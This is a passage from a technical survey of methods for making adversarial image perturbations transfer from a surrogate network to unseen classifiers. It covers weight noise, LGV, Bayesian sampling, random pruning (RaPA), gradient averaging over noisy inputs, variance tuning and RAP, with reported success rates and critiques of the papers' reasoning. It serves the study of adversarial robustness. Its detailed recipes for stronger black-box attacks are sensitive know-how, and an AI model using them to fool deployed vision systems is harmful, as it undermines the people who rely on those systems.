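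Weight noise also changes the gradient, so the two experiments are more similar than they look. If the noise e is small, the gradient of the noisy network is approximately

∇ₓJ(x, y, w₀ + e) ≈ ∇ₓJ(x, y, w₀) + J e

The matrix J (not the loss J(x, y, w)) has a row for each pixel value and a column for each weight, and describes how the input gradient changes with the weights. If e has standard deviation σ, the gradient is therefore normally distributed around the original gradient with covariance σ²JJᵀ. Plain gradient noise has covariance σ²I, so every pixel value gets independent noise with the same variance.

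Under weight noise, the average output of the sign step at pixel i is 2Φ(gᵢ/(σ‖Jᵢ‖)) − 1, where Jᵢ is the matrix's row for that pixel, so the noise shrinks the average sign by a different amount at each pixel. Suppose two pixels both have a gradient of 1, but weight noise changes the first gradient with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the second with a standard deviation of 5. The first pixel's average sign is almost exactly 1, and the second's is 0.16. Noise added directly to the gradient with a standard deviation of 1 would give both pixels an average sign of 0.68.

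Weight noise thus reduces the influence of the parts of the gradient that depend on the surrogate's exact weights. Those parts seem less likely to transfer, because a different network has different weights. This is a guess, since a separately trained network may have weights far from the surrogate's, and a network with another architecture doesn't share its weight space. The smaller gains against VGG and Inception fit that limitation.

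The first-order argument can't be the whole explanation. It implies that the average gradient over many noisy networks is the original gradient, so an attacker who averages enough of them should end up with plain I-FGSM. Weight noise also helps more under the L2 budget, where the step keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries and there is no sign function for the noise to soften. The curvature that the approximation leaves out and the attack's different path probably matter too.

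### One random network, or a new one at each step

A noisy copy of the surrogate might simply be a better surrogate than the original. *LGV* has a check on this. The researchers moved the weights along ten random directions, to distances of up to 100 from the original network, and ran the entire attack on each fixed result. None of the ten directions improved transfer, which got steadily worse with distance. (Noise of 0.005 on each of ResNet-50's 25.6 million weights moves the network by a distance of about 25, well inside that range.)

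Adding noise to the weights therefore helps transfer only if the noise is redrawn at each step. With a fixed network, the attack can exploit the same quirks for all 50 steps, including any that the noise has added. Redrawing the noise prevents this in much the same way as random resizing does.

### LGV: better networks to draw from

Random noise moves the weights in arbitrary directions, most of which training would never take. LGV, short for "large geometric vicinity", collects nearby networks by continuing the training instead:

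1. Start from the trained ResNet-50 and train it for ten more epochs (passes over the training set) at a constant learning rate of 0.05, half the rate at the start of its original training.
2. Save the weights four times per epoch, which gives 40 networks.
3. Shuffle the 40 networks and run I-FGSM, taking each step's gradient from the next network in the list and returning to the first after the last.

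The extra training adds under 8% to the computation needed to train the original network, and the attack still computes one gradient per step. The learning rate is high enough to push the network out of its original minimum, and the training loss rises from 0.95 to 3.1 during the first extra epochs.

These are the averages over the eight targets under the L∞ budget, calculated from the paper's results:

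| Attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain I-FGSM | 23.1% |
| Weight noise | 31.4% |
| Input diversity | 47.1% |
| Single network with the average of LGV's weights | 50.3% |
| Averaged network with weight noise | 55.8% |
| LGV | 70.9% |
| LGV with input diversity and momentum | 81.6% |

The 40 networks that LGV collects are generally worse surrogates individually than the network they started from, but averaging their weights gives a single network that more than doubles the average success of plain I-FGSM, without any randomness in the attack. So a better choice of surrogate can improve transfer more than adding random noise to an ordinary one. Rotating through the collected networks adds another 20 points.

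That last gain is also a problem for the first-order argument. By the same approximation, the average gradient of the 40 networks should roughly equal the gradient of the averaged network, yet the two attacks differ by 20 points.

The best evidence that the direction of the noise matters comes from a transplant. The researchers ran LGV on one ResNet-50, recorded how each saved network differed from their average, halved these differences, and added them to a second, ordinary ResNet-50 from an independent training run. This surrogate changes at each step just as the one with plain weight noise does, and it has the same centre. Its average success rate was 40.7%, compared with 31.7% for plain noise in the same experiment. The gain can't come from a better starting network, so it must come from how the weights vary. Without the halving, however, the differences were too large for the ordinary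 network and transfer collapsed. (The paper connects this to flatness, since an ordinary network's loss rises faster as its weights move.)

Even the order in which LGV uses its networks hardly needs to be random. The attacker collects the 40 networks once, shuffles them and then uses them in turn. A fixed order would give the attack the same variety, so the benefit seems to come from changing the network from step to step.

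### Sampling from a distribution of networks

Bayesian methods offer a more principled reason to vary the weights. Training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order, so to an attacker who knows the architecture and the training set but not the target's weights, those weights are a random draw. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same group, argues that the distribution of this draw is close to the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over weights given the training data. The best transfer attack would then minimize the average probability of the right answer over that posterior.

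Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly, so Gubri and colleagues sample from it approximately with a method called cSGLD. In each cycle, the method raises the learning rate to reach a new region of good weights, then lowers it and adds noise while saving several networks from that region. On ImageNet, each cycle lasts 45 epochs and yields three networks. The attack computes each step's gradient on one saved network, so it takes as much computation as an attack on a single network.

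Compared with one ResNet-50 trained for the same 135 epochs, this surrogate raised the success rate of I-FGSM under an L∞ budget from 47.8% to 78.7% on another ResNet-50, from 23.4% to 61.5% on DenseNet-121 and from 12.8% to 31.1% on EfficientNet-B0. In a longer training run, an attacker would have needed more than four separately trained networks, and 2.5 times the training computation, to match the cSGLD surrogate on a target of the same architecture.

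On ImageNet, most of the improvement came from visiting several separate regions of good weights, and methods that stayed near one region did less well. This fits with LGV, whose learning rate is high enough to leave the original minimum. Both results suggest that small random noise around one set of weights gives too little variety, or the wrong kind.

Li and Guo, who also worked on TA-Bench, started from the simplest possible distribution, a normal distribution centred on the weights of an already trained network. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, used a ResNet-18 surrogate, an L∞ budget of 4/255 and six targets with other architectures. These are the average success rates over ten runs:

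| Surrogate | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed network | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Weight noise, no extra training | 36.2% | 57.4% |
| Weight noise after fine-tuning | 47.0% | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning and a learned noise pattern | 50.7% | 83.4% |

The second row confirms the result from *LGV* on another dataset and architecture, with a gain of 14.3 points for I-FGSM. Some of this gain may come from averaging, because Li and colleagues average the loss over a set of sampled networks at each step, while *LGV* uses one network per step. The FGSM column supports this. FGSM takes only one step, so it can't change networks between steps, and its 5.7-point gain must come from combining several networks in one gradient. The first-order argument predicts almost no gain from combining networks this way.

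The fine-tuning gives the largest improvement. It trains the network to classify images correctly even after the worst likely small change to its weights, so that more of the sampled networks work well. Among 100 sampled noisy networks, the lowest accuracy on clean images rose from 90.6% before fine-tuning to 91.9% after. The last row uses a noise pattern learned from the training run, by a method called SWAG, instead of equal noise on every weight. On ImageNet with a budget of 8/255, the paper's method reached a 73.1% success rate against Inception v3, compared with 45.8% for LGV and 15.6% for plain I-FGSM.

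In a follow-up, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) found that adding noise to the input as well as the weights raised the average success rate on ten ImageNet targets by another 17 points, without fine-tuning.

### Ghost networks and random pruning

Ghost networks, a 2018 method, vary the surrogate without training it or estimating any distribution. They randomly switch off some of its internal signals (dropout) or, in networks such as ResNet, multiply the shortcuts between layers by random factors. In *LGV*'s tests, with factors from 0.78 to 1.22, ghost networks had an average L∞ success rate of 33.6%, slightly above the 31.4% for weight noise. Adding them to LGV lowered its average from 70.9% to 69.0%, but adding them to the cSGLD surrogate helped. Extra variety may have helped cSGLD more because it had only nine networks,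 compared with LGV's 40.

The most recent of these methods, *RaPA* (CVPR 2026), also has the strongest results on targeted attacks. Su, Li and colleagues found that targeted examples depend heavily on a tiny share of the surrogate's weights. Their examples, made on a ResNet-50 with input diversity, fooled it 98.2% of the time, but only 16.0% still worked once the researchers set the 0.5% of weights that mattered most for each example to zero. Removing the least important 0.5% made no difference. An example that depends so heavily on a few weights is unlikely to fool a network that doesn't have them.

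RaPA (random parameter pruning attack) sets a random share of the weights (5% for ResNet-50) to zero before computing each gradient. It prunes only the normalization and linear layers, and averages five gradients per step, each from a differently pruned network. This makes the examples depend less on particular weights. After the same removal of the top 0.5% of weights, 64.5% of the examples still fooled the surrogate.

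The main experiments used targeted attacks with perturbations of up to 16/255 and 1,000 steps. The table shows average success rates with a ResNet-50 surrogate. The first column covers nine other convolutional networks (the paper's average also includes the surrogate), and the second covers five transformers and CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text.

| Attack | Convolutional targets | Transformers and CLIP |
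|---|---|---|
| Random resizing (RDI) | 57.6% | 9.2% |
| Pruning weights rated unimportant (MUP) | 77.2% | 20.7% |
| Mixing in features of clean images (CFM) | 85.3% | 32.2% |
| RaPA | 88.0% | 45.0% |

All four attacks also use momentum and a blurred gradient, and MUP and CFM include random resizing. The comparison is therefore between different kinds of randomness added to an already random attack. RaPA's advantage over CFM is small on convolutional targets and large on transformers.

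Su and colleagues also tried deliberately removing the most important weights at each step, which should reduce the dependence more directly. This did worse than random pruning, which reached an average success rate of 72.4% over 16 models. Deliberately removing 1% of the weights gave 0.2%, because the surrogate no longer worked properly, and removing 0.001% gave 38.9%, below the 42.0% from random resizing alone. This is one of the few direct comparisons of random and deliberate changes to the weights, but it doesn't rule out a gentler deterministic method, because the deliberate version removes the weights the network depends on most.

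The result also depends on which layers are pruned. Pruning only ResNet-50's normalization layers, which contain a very small share of its weights, gave 72.1%. Pruning only the final linear layer gave 41.1%, about the same as no pruning.

The paper's mathematical explanation is weaker than its experiments. It claims that averaging the loss over random prunings is equivalent to adding a penalty, p(1 − p)/2 · Σ Hᵢᵢθᵢ², where p is the share of weights pruned, θᵢ is a weight and Hᵢᵢ is the curvature of the loss with respect to it. The derivation treats the average change in each weight as zero. But setting a weight to zero with probability p lowers it by pθᵢ on average, which adds a term of the same order in p as the penalty. This term would vanish if the attack scaled up the remaining weights to compensate, as many dropout implementations do, but the paper's formulas don't include that scaling.

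The measurements of dependence don't fully explain transfer either. By the paper's own measure, the Admix attack spreads importance more evenly over the surrogate's weights than CFM does, yet it transfers less well.

Like random resizing, RaPA needs long runs. With 300 steps and one gradient per step, its average success rate over the 16 models was 54.5%, below CFM's 59.2%. With 500 steps and five gradients per step, RaPA led 70.4% to 65.1%, and its lead grew with further computation. For untargeted attacks, Su and colleagues found no clear advantage, because CFM already succeeded 98.2% of the time at this budget. They didn't report results for a smaller budget, where there would be more room for a difference.

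## Noise on the input, and gradient averaging

Random noise on the gradient did not improve transfer in the *LGV* experiments. Noise on the image does, especially when the attacker averages over many noisy copies. The two calculations look almost the same:

noise on the gradient: ∇J(x) + e

noise on the image: ∇J(x + ξ)

Here e and ξ are random draws with mean zero. Averaging ∇J(x) + e over many draws cancels the noise and leaves ∇J(x), the gradient that plain I-FGSM uses. Averaging ∇J(x + ξ) gives something new:

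E[∇J(x + ξ)] = ∇J_σ(x), where J_σ(x) = E[J(x + ξ)]

The smoothed loss is J_σ(x) = E[J(x + η)], where E is the average over zero-mean noise η with standard deviation σ. Its gradient equals the average gradient of J over noisy versions of x, because the average slope of many shifted curves is the slope of their average. An attacker who averages gradients over noisy images is therefore maximizing J_σ instead of J. If the loss were linear, the two would be identical, so noise on the image matters only where the loss bends within the range of the noise.

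### A rippled loss in one dimension

Suppose that moving one pixel by x levels gives the loss

J(x) = x + 2 sin(2x)

The loss rises by one per level overall, with a ripple that repeats about every three levels. Its slope is 1 + 4 cos(2x), which varies between −3 and 5. I-FGSM with a step of one level starts at 0, where the slope is 5, and moves to 1. The slope there is −0.7, so it moves back to 0 and keeps alternating between the two points. Its loss never exceeds 2.8, while the loss at the edge of an 8-level budget is 7.4.

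Normal noise shrinks the ripple and leaves the overall rise alone:

J_σ(x) = x + 2 · exp(−2σ²) · sin(2x)

| Noise σ (levels) | Range of slopes | Positions where the slope is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 to 5 | 42% |
| 0.5 | −1.4 to 3.4 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | none |
| 2 | almost exactly 1 | none |

With σ = 1, the smoothed slope is positive everywhere, so the attack goes straight to 8. Another network trained on the same images might have the same overall rise but ripples in different places. Moving the pixel to 8 would raise that network's loss too, while a position chosen to fit the surrogate's ripple might not. *The Ultimate Combo* (2023) generalizes the shrinking ripple with a theorem that the gradient of a function smoothed with Gaussian noise changes more slowly from point to point as σ grows.

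The attacker can't compute the smoothed loss exactly and has to estimate its slope from random draws. With σ = 2, a single noisy slope is positive only 58% of the time, so a sign step moves the pixel an average of 0.16 levels in the useful direction. The average of 20 noisy slopes is positive about 94% of the time, which raises the average movement to 0.89 levels. Taking many steps with one draw each also works, but steps in the wrong direction keep moving the pixel back from the 8-level limit. It ends up an average of 2.6 levels short, compared with less than 0.1 for 20 draws per step.

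### Averaging over noisy copies

The attack that Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, proposed uses this idea directly. (They are a different group from Wu, Wang and others, who wrote *Skip Connections Matter*.) The formal problem is to maximize E[J(x′ + ξ)] over all images x′ within ε of the original. Each step goes as follows:

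1. Make m copies of the current image and add fresh normal noise to each.
2. Compute the surrogate's gradient on every copy and average the m gradients.
3. Take an ordinary I-FGSM step with the sign of the average, and clip to the budget.

The noise had a standard deviation of 15 pixel levels, equal to the budget in the main experiments. It can be that large because none of it ends up in the finished example.

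Wu and colleagues argue that even well-trained networks have gradients that fluctuate a lot from point to point, and that these fluctuations differ between networks. To check this, they measured the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the target's on 5,000 images, for two pairs of networks. Averaging over noisy copies of each image made the two gradients more similar, and the similarity kept rising with the number of copies. They also split a ResNet-34's gradient into the averaged direction and the remainder. A small change in either direction fooled the ResNet-34, but only the averaged direction easily fooled a DenseNet-121. They show this second test for only one image, as an illustration.

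The main experiment used five ImageNet networks as surrogates and targets for each other. These are some of the success rates:

| Surrogate → target | FGSM | FGSM, averaged | I-FGSM | I-FGSM, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-152 | 34.4% | 66.7% | 50.1% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-152 → DenseNet-121 | 39.2% | 67.2% | 52.5% | 81.3% |
| ResNet-34 → VGG-13 | 54.4% | 70.5% | 53.8% | 74.8% |
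| VGG-13 → ResNet-152 | 16.0% | 34.4% | 14.3% | 33.5% |
| VGG-13 → VGG-19 | 54.2% | 84.6% | 90.6% | 96.4% |
| Average of all 20 pairs | 39.5% | 65.0% | 47.4% | 71.6% |

Both versions of I-FGSM computed 100 gradients per image. The plain attack took 100 steps of one level, and the averaged attack took five steps of five levels with 20 copies each. The difference in step count matters because long runs can weaken I-FGSM on other networks. Another experiment in the same paper includes a five-step plain attack, which helps to rule out step count as the explanation. From DenseNet-121 to VGG-13, plain I-FGSM succeeded 58.7% of the time with five steps and 62.2% with 100, while the averaged attack reached 82.2%. From VGG-13 to DenseNet-121, the corresponding rates were 15.9%, 24.1% and 49.2%. The two experiments used different images, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of 20 points or more.

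The one-step results are even clearer evidence, because the FGSM perturbations with and without averaging have practically the same length and differ only in direction. Averaging used 20 gradients instead of one, but extra gradients would not help plain FGSM because they would all be identical. The better direction alone therefore raised the average success rate by about 25 points.

More copies gave a higher success rate at every budget tested. The best noise level was about 15 for a ResNet-18 surrogate and 20 for a DenseNet-161. Too little noise leaves the ripples in place, and too much averages over images that barely resemble the original.

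Averaging also needs a surrogate whose overall shape resembles the target's. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 10, it raised FGSM's success rate from 71.6% to 90.0% when transferring from a ResNet-20 to a DenseNet. When transferring from LeNet, a small, old network with 76.9% accuracy on clean images, averaging left the success rates against both other networks unchanged at about 29%.

### Variance tuning

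Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, combined a similar average with momentum. At step t, their attack does the following:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image, ∇J(xₜ).
2. Add a correction vₜ that was computed during the previous step (zero at the start).
3. Rescale the sum and add it to a running total of past gradients.
4. Compute the next correction, which is the average gradient at 20 random neighbours of xₜ minus the gradient at xₜ itself.
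5. Move every pixel by α in the direction of the running total's sign.

Each neighbour is the current image plus uniform noise of up to 1.5 times the budget, or 24 pixel levels at ε = 16. The correction, which the paper calls "gradient variance", is a difference between two gradients, not a statistical variance.

Writing out the sum in the second step makes the method easier to understand:

∇J(xₜ) + vₜ = (average gradient around xₜ₋₁) + (∇J(xₜ) − ∇J(xₜ₋₁))

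Variance tuning adds two terms. One is the average gradient that Wu, Zhu and others use, but with uniform noise and taken from the previous step. The other is the change in the plain gradient since that step, which brings the ripples back in. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the neighbours are spread widely enough for their average slope to be 1. After the first move from 0 to 1, the plain slope has changed by −5.7, so the sum is −4.7 and the attack goes back to 0. Without momentum, variance tuning is stuck in the same loop as I-FGSM. With momentum, it reaches 8 after nine steps.

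The attack clearly improved on momentum alone. Wang and He made examples from 1,000 ImageNet images on an Inception v3, with ε = 16 and ten steps:

| Target | Momentum | Momentum and variance tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 43.6% | 71.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 42.4% | 68.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 35.7% | 60.2% |
| Inception v3 (adv., 3 models) | 13.1% | 32.8% |
| Inception v3 (adv., 4 models) | 12.8% | 31.2% |
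| Inception-ResNet v2 (adv.) | 6.2% | 17.5% |

Both attacks had a 100% success rate on the surrogate. The gains were smaller when the baseline already included random resizing, a blurred gradient and an average over five dimmed copies, at 3 to 7 points on the three ordinary targets but still 14 to 20 points on the adversarially trained ones.

Even a small neighbourhood, a fifth of the budget, helped noticeably. Success against ordinary targets peaked when the neighbourhood was 1.5 times the budget, but success against adversarially trained targets was still rising at that size. Sampling more than 20 neighbours added little.

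The comparison isn't fair on computation, though, because variance tuning computes 21 gradients per step and the momentum baseline computes one. Wang and He don't test the baseline with simple averaging over 21 gradients per step.

### The re-test with equal computation

Li and colleagues ran that missing comparison in TA-Bench for three attacks that average gradients over randomly changed inputs. Besides variance tuning, they tested IR, which drops random patches of the perturbation, and TAIG, which uses scaled and noisy versions of the image. They gave each attack a baseline with the same kind of random change and the same number of gradient computations, but without the method's other components. The baseline for variance tuning averages gradients over images with uniform noise.

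All three baselines reduced the targets' average accuracy more than the published methods did, under both the L∞ and L2 budgets. Li and colleagues conclude that random input changes and averaging may be the most effective part of these methods. For variance tuning, this fits the algebra above, since the baseline leaves out the term that brings the ripples back.

This result is an average over surrogates in a single setting, with 100 steps and a budget of 8/255. Variance tuning might still beat simple averaging with ten steps and a budget of 16/255. But without a test like this one, we can't attribute its large lead over momentum in the original paper to the correction term.

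### What one noisy copy per step adds

TA-Bench also includes a much cheaper form of input noise, with a single noisy copy per step and no averaging. Under the L∞ budget, the noise on each pixel value is uniform between −ε and ε. Under the L2 budget, it is uniform between −ε/√(HW) and ε/√(HW) for an image of height H and width W, or up to about 5.7 levels either way at 224 × 224 pixels. These are the targets' average accuracies, where lower means a stronger attack:

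| Attack | No noise | One noisy copy per step |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, L∞ | 91.58% | 89.32% |
| PGD, L∞ | 91.84% | 89.83% |
| I-FGSM, L2 | 92.31% | 91.18% |
| PGD, L2 | 92.60% | 91.51% |

Noise helped I-FGSM with all ten surrogates under both budgets. Under the L∞ budget, the gain ranged from 0.7 points with Inception v3 to 5.5 points with ConvNeXt-B.

PGD's random start under the L∞ budget draws from the same uniform distribution. Drawing the noise once and keeping it in the image raises the target models' accuracy by 0.26 points, while redrawing it at every step and using it only to compute the gradient lowers their accuracy by 2.26 points.

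A gain of two points is far below the 24 points that averaging added to I-FGSM in the experiments of Wu and colleagues. The two set-ups differ in budget, targets, pre-processing and noise. Uniform noise of up to 8 levels has a standard deviation of 4.6 levels, a little over half the budget, whereas Wu, Zhu and others used noise as large as the budget and averaged the gradients of 20 copies. No experiment here shows which difference matters most.

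The strongest combination in TA-Bench uses one noisy copy per step, together with dropped patches, diverse inputs, random shifts of up to 3 pixels and a form of momentum. It cut the targets' average accuracy by 49 points, to 42.42%. The effect of noise alone suggests that it accounts for little of that drop, but the effects of combined methods may not add up. Li and colleagues give detailed results only for the weakest and strongest combinations. All ten of the strongest include noise, so there is no otherwise identical attack without it. Running the best combination without noise would show how much noise contributes.

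### Adding randomness and reducing variance

Input diversity adds randomness to an attack, and its inventors credit that randomness for the better transfer. Wu, Zhu and others call their method "variance-reduced", and variance tuning has a similar rationale. Methods that add randomness and methods meant to reduce variance both improve transfer, which seems contradictory.

The word "variance" covers two different things here. One is how much the surrogate's gradient changes from place to place, which is the ripple in the example. The other is sampling error, meaning how much an attacker's estimate of the smoothed gradient changes from one set of random draws to the next. With m independent draws, the estimate is

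∇J_σ(x) + error, where the error's standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√m

Plain I-FGSM draws nothing at random, so it has no sampling error, but the ripple still affects it. Adding noise to the image removes the ripple by changing the objective, but also introduces sampling error. Averaging more noisy copies reduces this error. On this reading, the gain comes from the new objective, and the randomness only adds error to the estimate of it.

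Gradient refining comes closest to testing the cost on its own, because it keeps the random transformation the same and changes only the number of draws. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Gradient Refining*, averaged the gradients of 11 randomly resized and padded copies at each of eight steps, which should cut the sampling error to about 30% of its original size. They used 5,000 ImageNet images, a ResNet-101 surrogate and a budget of 16/255. These are the average success rates against three other networks:

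| Attack | One copy per step | 11 copies per step |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse inputs | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Diverse inputs and a blurred gradient | 60.2% | 69.3% |
| Diverse inputs, blurred gradient and momentum | 76.1% | 82.1% |

The success rate rose with the number of copies and levelled off after about 11, as one would expect if sampling error lowers it. Once that error is small, reducing it further can't help, and the objective limits the success rate. Averaging added only 2.6 points for diverse inputs alone, whereas input diversity itself more than doubled I-FGSM's success rate against several ordinary targets in the experiments of Xie and others. Changing the objective therefore seems to matter more than estimating it precisely, although the two experiments used different settings.

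### The variance-reduced ensemble attack

A third method with "variance" in its name doesn't fit this account so neatly. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, attack several surrogates at once. The usual ensemble attack combines the outputs of all the surrogates at every step, so it has no sampling error to reduce. The new attack adds a random inner loop to each step:

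1. Compute the ensemble's gradient g at the current image xₜ, and make a working copy of the image.
2. Pick one surrogate at random. Compute its gradient at the working copy, subtract its gradient at xₜ, and add g.
3. Add the result to a running total, and move the working copy by 1.6 levels in the direction of the total's sign.
4. Repeat the random pick and the move 16 times (for four surrogates), then discard the working copy and use the running total to take one real step from xₜ.

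The subtraction in the second step cancels most of the error from using a single surrogate. While the working copy is still at xₜ, the result equals g, whichever surrogate the attack picks.

With three surrogates and a fourth network held out as the target, the average success rate rose from 62.8% to 79.0% for I-FGSM and from 84.1% to 93.6% with momentum. For a baseline that already combined several input changes, the rate rose from 97.1% to 98.4%. Xiong and colleagues averaged their own attack's results over five random seeds.

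This attack adds randomness that its baseline lacks and then removes only some of it, so lower sampling error can't be why it does better. The inner loop may help because its running total combines gradients from a wide region, much as averaging over noisy copies does. Its sixteen moves of 1.6 levels can take a pixel from its clean value to the edge of the budget. Xiong and colleagues don't report results for the inner loop without the subtraction, or with the full ensemble gradient at every move. Those two tests would show whether the variance reduction contributes anything.

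With four surrogates, their attack needs nine times as many gradients per step as the usual ensemble attack. To compensate, they gave the usual attack more steps, but its success rate on other networks fell. The long-run experiments with I-FGSM showed that more steps are a poor use of extra gradients for a deterministic attack. Averaging the ensemble's gradient over nine noisy copies of the input would have been a stronger baseline.

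The four methods differ a lot in how much computation they allow their baselines. The table counts gradients per image:

| Method | Baseline in the original paper | Baseline's gradients | Method's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over noisy copies | I-FGSM | 100 | 100 |
| Variance tuning | Momentum | 10 | 210 |
| Gradient refining | One random transformation per step | 8 | 88 |
| Variance-reduced ensemble (four surrogates) | Full ensemble | 40 | 360 |

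### Is sampling error only a cost?

If the benefit comes from averaging gradients rather than from randomness itself, the least random version of each attack should transfer best. The evidence mostly agrees. In the one-step experiments of Wu and colleagues, more copies always helped, and with enough copies the attack is practically deterministic. In variance tuning and gradient refining, success also rose with the number of samples, then rose more slowly or levelled off. *LGV*'s gradient noise adds random error without changing the objective, and it didn't help. In the CAAD 2018 experiments, a deterministic blur of the gradient gave part of the benefit of random shifts.

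Wang and He say their method makes the update direction more stable and helps the attack escape poor local optima. Sampling error might also help an attack escape, by moving it off a narrow peak. None of these experiments rules that out, because adding copies always added computation too.

A direct test would fix the total at 100 gradients per image and divide it differently, for example into 100 steps with one noisy copy each, 20 steps with five, or five steps with 20. The step size would have to change with the number of steps so that every version could move a pixel equally far. If sampling error only weakens the attack, the versions with few copies should do no better than the others. They may not do much worse, since momentum averages gradients across steps without extra computation. TA-Bench's strongest combination uses one noisy copy per step, with 100 steps and momentum.

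## Do stochastic attacks transfer better because they find flatter maxima?

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image helps transfer, and a common explanation is that this smooths the loss and so favours flat maxima, which are points of high loss whose surroundings also have high loss. The evidence only partly supports this explanation. A deterministic attack that searches for flat regions also transfers better than I-FGSM, so an attack can benefit from flatness without randomness. But random resizing alone transfers better than that attack while using a seventh as many gradients, and in an experiment with 31 targets, the choice of surrogates usually mattered more than flatness.

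### Why a flat maximum might transfer

Two networks trained on the same images learn similar loss surfaces that don't line up exactly. In the simplest case, the target's surface is the surrogate's surface shifted by a small unknown amount δ:

J_target(x) = J(x + δ)

The attacker can't know δ. If the entries of δ are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the target's expected loss is the average of J(x + δ) over all shifts, which is the smoothed loss J_σ(x). An attacker who adds noise to the image therefore maximizes the expected loss of a randomly shifted target.

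A second-order expansion shows how this depends on flatness:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + ∇J · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Averaging over δ removes the gradient term and leaves only the diagonal of H:

J_σ(x) ≈ J(x) + (σ²/2) · tr(H)

The trace tr(H) adds up the curvature over all pixel values. It is negative at a peak, and more negative at a sharp peak than at a flat one. Suppose that one pixel can reach either of two peaks:

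| | Sharp peak | Flat peak |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at distance d from the top | 10 − 2d² | 8 − 0.1d² |
| Curvature | −4 | −0.2 |
| Target's loss after a shift of 0.5 levels | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Target's loss after a shift of 2 levels | 2.0 | 7.6 |

The sharp peak is better on the surrogate, but the flat peak is better on the target once the shift exceeds about one level. Smoothing with σ = 2 gives the same values as the last row, so an attack with that much noise would choose the flat peak.

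Flatness is useful only when the loss is also high, since a region of low loss can be flat too. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) describes keeping both as a significant challenge.

### A search for flat regions without random noise

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, tested the idea with an attack called RAP. It looks for an image whose worst neighbour still has high loss:

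maximize over x′ the lowest value of J(x′ + n), where no entry of n exceeds εₙ

Each step goes as follows:

1. Start with n = 0.
2. Take several sign-gradient steps of 2/255 on n that lower the loss, staying within εₙ. This gives the reverse perturbation.
3. Compute the gradient at x′ + n.
4. Apply an ordinary I-FGSM step to x′ itself, and discard n.

The last two steps are the same as in an attack with input noise, except that the attacker calculates the shift instead of drawing it at random. Qin and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images, a budget of 16/255 and 400 steps. Four networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception v3) served as surrogates and targets for one another. These are the average success rates over the 12 pairs:

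| Attack | Without RAP | With RAP |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 57.6% | 66.9% |
| Momentum | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| Diverse inputs | 75.6% | 86.4% |

The first two rows involve no random draws within an attack, so their gains can't come from randomness. The gains do depend on the surrogate. With I-FGSM, RAP added 15.9 points when the surrogate was ResNet-50 but only 1.2 when it was VGG-16, which is small enough to be noise. With momentum, however, RAP added 13 points from VGG-16.

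RAP also improves transfer in long runs. In targeted attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, momentum alone succeeded 6.3% of the time after both 100 and 400 steps. When Qin and colleagues switched RAP on after the first 100 steps, the rate rose to 29.6% by step 400. Starting RAP from the first step gave 17.5%. They suggest that looking for a flat region is wasted effort while the attack is still weak on the surrogate.

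### How flat are these regions?

Qin and colleagues plotted the loss around finished adversarial examples along random directions, and it changed less for RAP examples than for the baselines. The loss around RAP examples is therefore flatter by that measure, but it can't be as flat as RAP's objective requires.

The reason is that the search radius εₙ was 16/255 for most attacks, the same as the perturbation budget. The inner search can therefore always choose the clean image, so in an untargeted attack the lowest loss in the region can't exceed the clean image's loss. If the inner search were perfect, the attack could gain almost nothing. RAP works in practice because a few sign steps don't find the neighbour with the lowest loss, which makes it hard to attribute its success to uniformly high loss over such a large region.

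The second-order formula also measures a different kind of flatness from the one RAP seeks. If the loss is roughly linear near the example, shifting every pixel value up or down at random by ρ changes the loss by about ρ times the gradient's L2 norm. The worst such shift changes it by ρ times the L1 norm, which is up to 388 times as large for a 224 × 224 colour image. The loss can therefore be flat in nearly every random direction but steep in the worst one.

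### RAP compared with random attacks

Random resizing alone succeeded more often than RAP alone (75.6% vs. 66.9%). It used 400 gradients per image, compared with about 2,800 for RAP added to I-FGSM. The gap in success rate was larger for targeted attacks. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, random resizing alone succeeded 62.6% of the time, while I-FGSM with late-started RAP succeeded 14.3% of the time.

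Another comparison gives both methods similar amounts of computation. The baseline combines momentum, a blurred gradient and one random resizing per step. One version averages ten random resizings per step, for 4,000 gradients, and the other adds RAP, for about 3,600. These are the targeted success rates from a ResNet-50:

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.9% | 62.8% | 10.9% |
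| Ten random resizings per step | 76.9% | 66.9% | 11.2% |
| RAP | 78.2% | 72.9% | 28.3% |
| Both | 86.1% | 79.5% | 32.8% |

RAP made better use of the extra gradients than further random draws did, especially against Inception v3. The baseline is already random and further draws only reduce its sampling error, so this doesn't show that RAP is better than randomness in general. On DenseNet-121, the two changes added 2.0 and 3.3 points separately and 11.2 points together, so they probably don't work in the same way.

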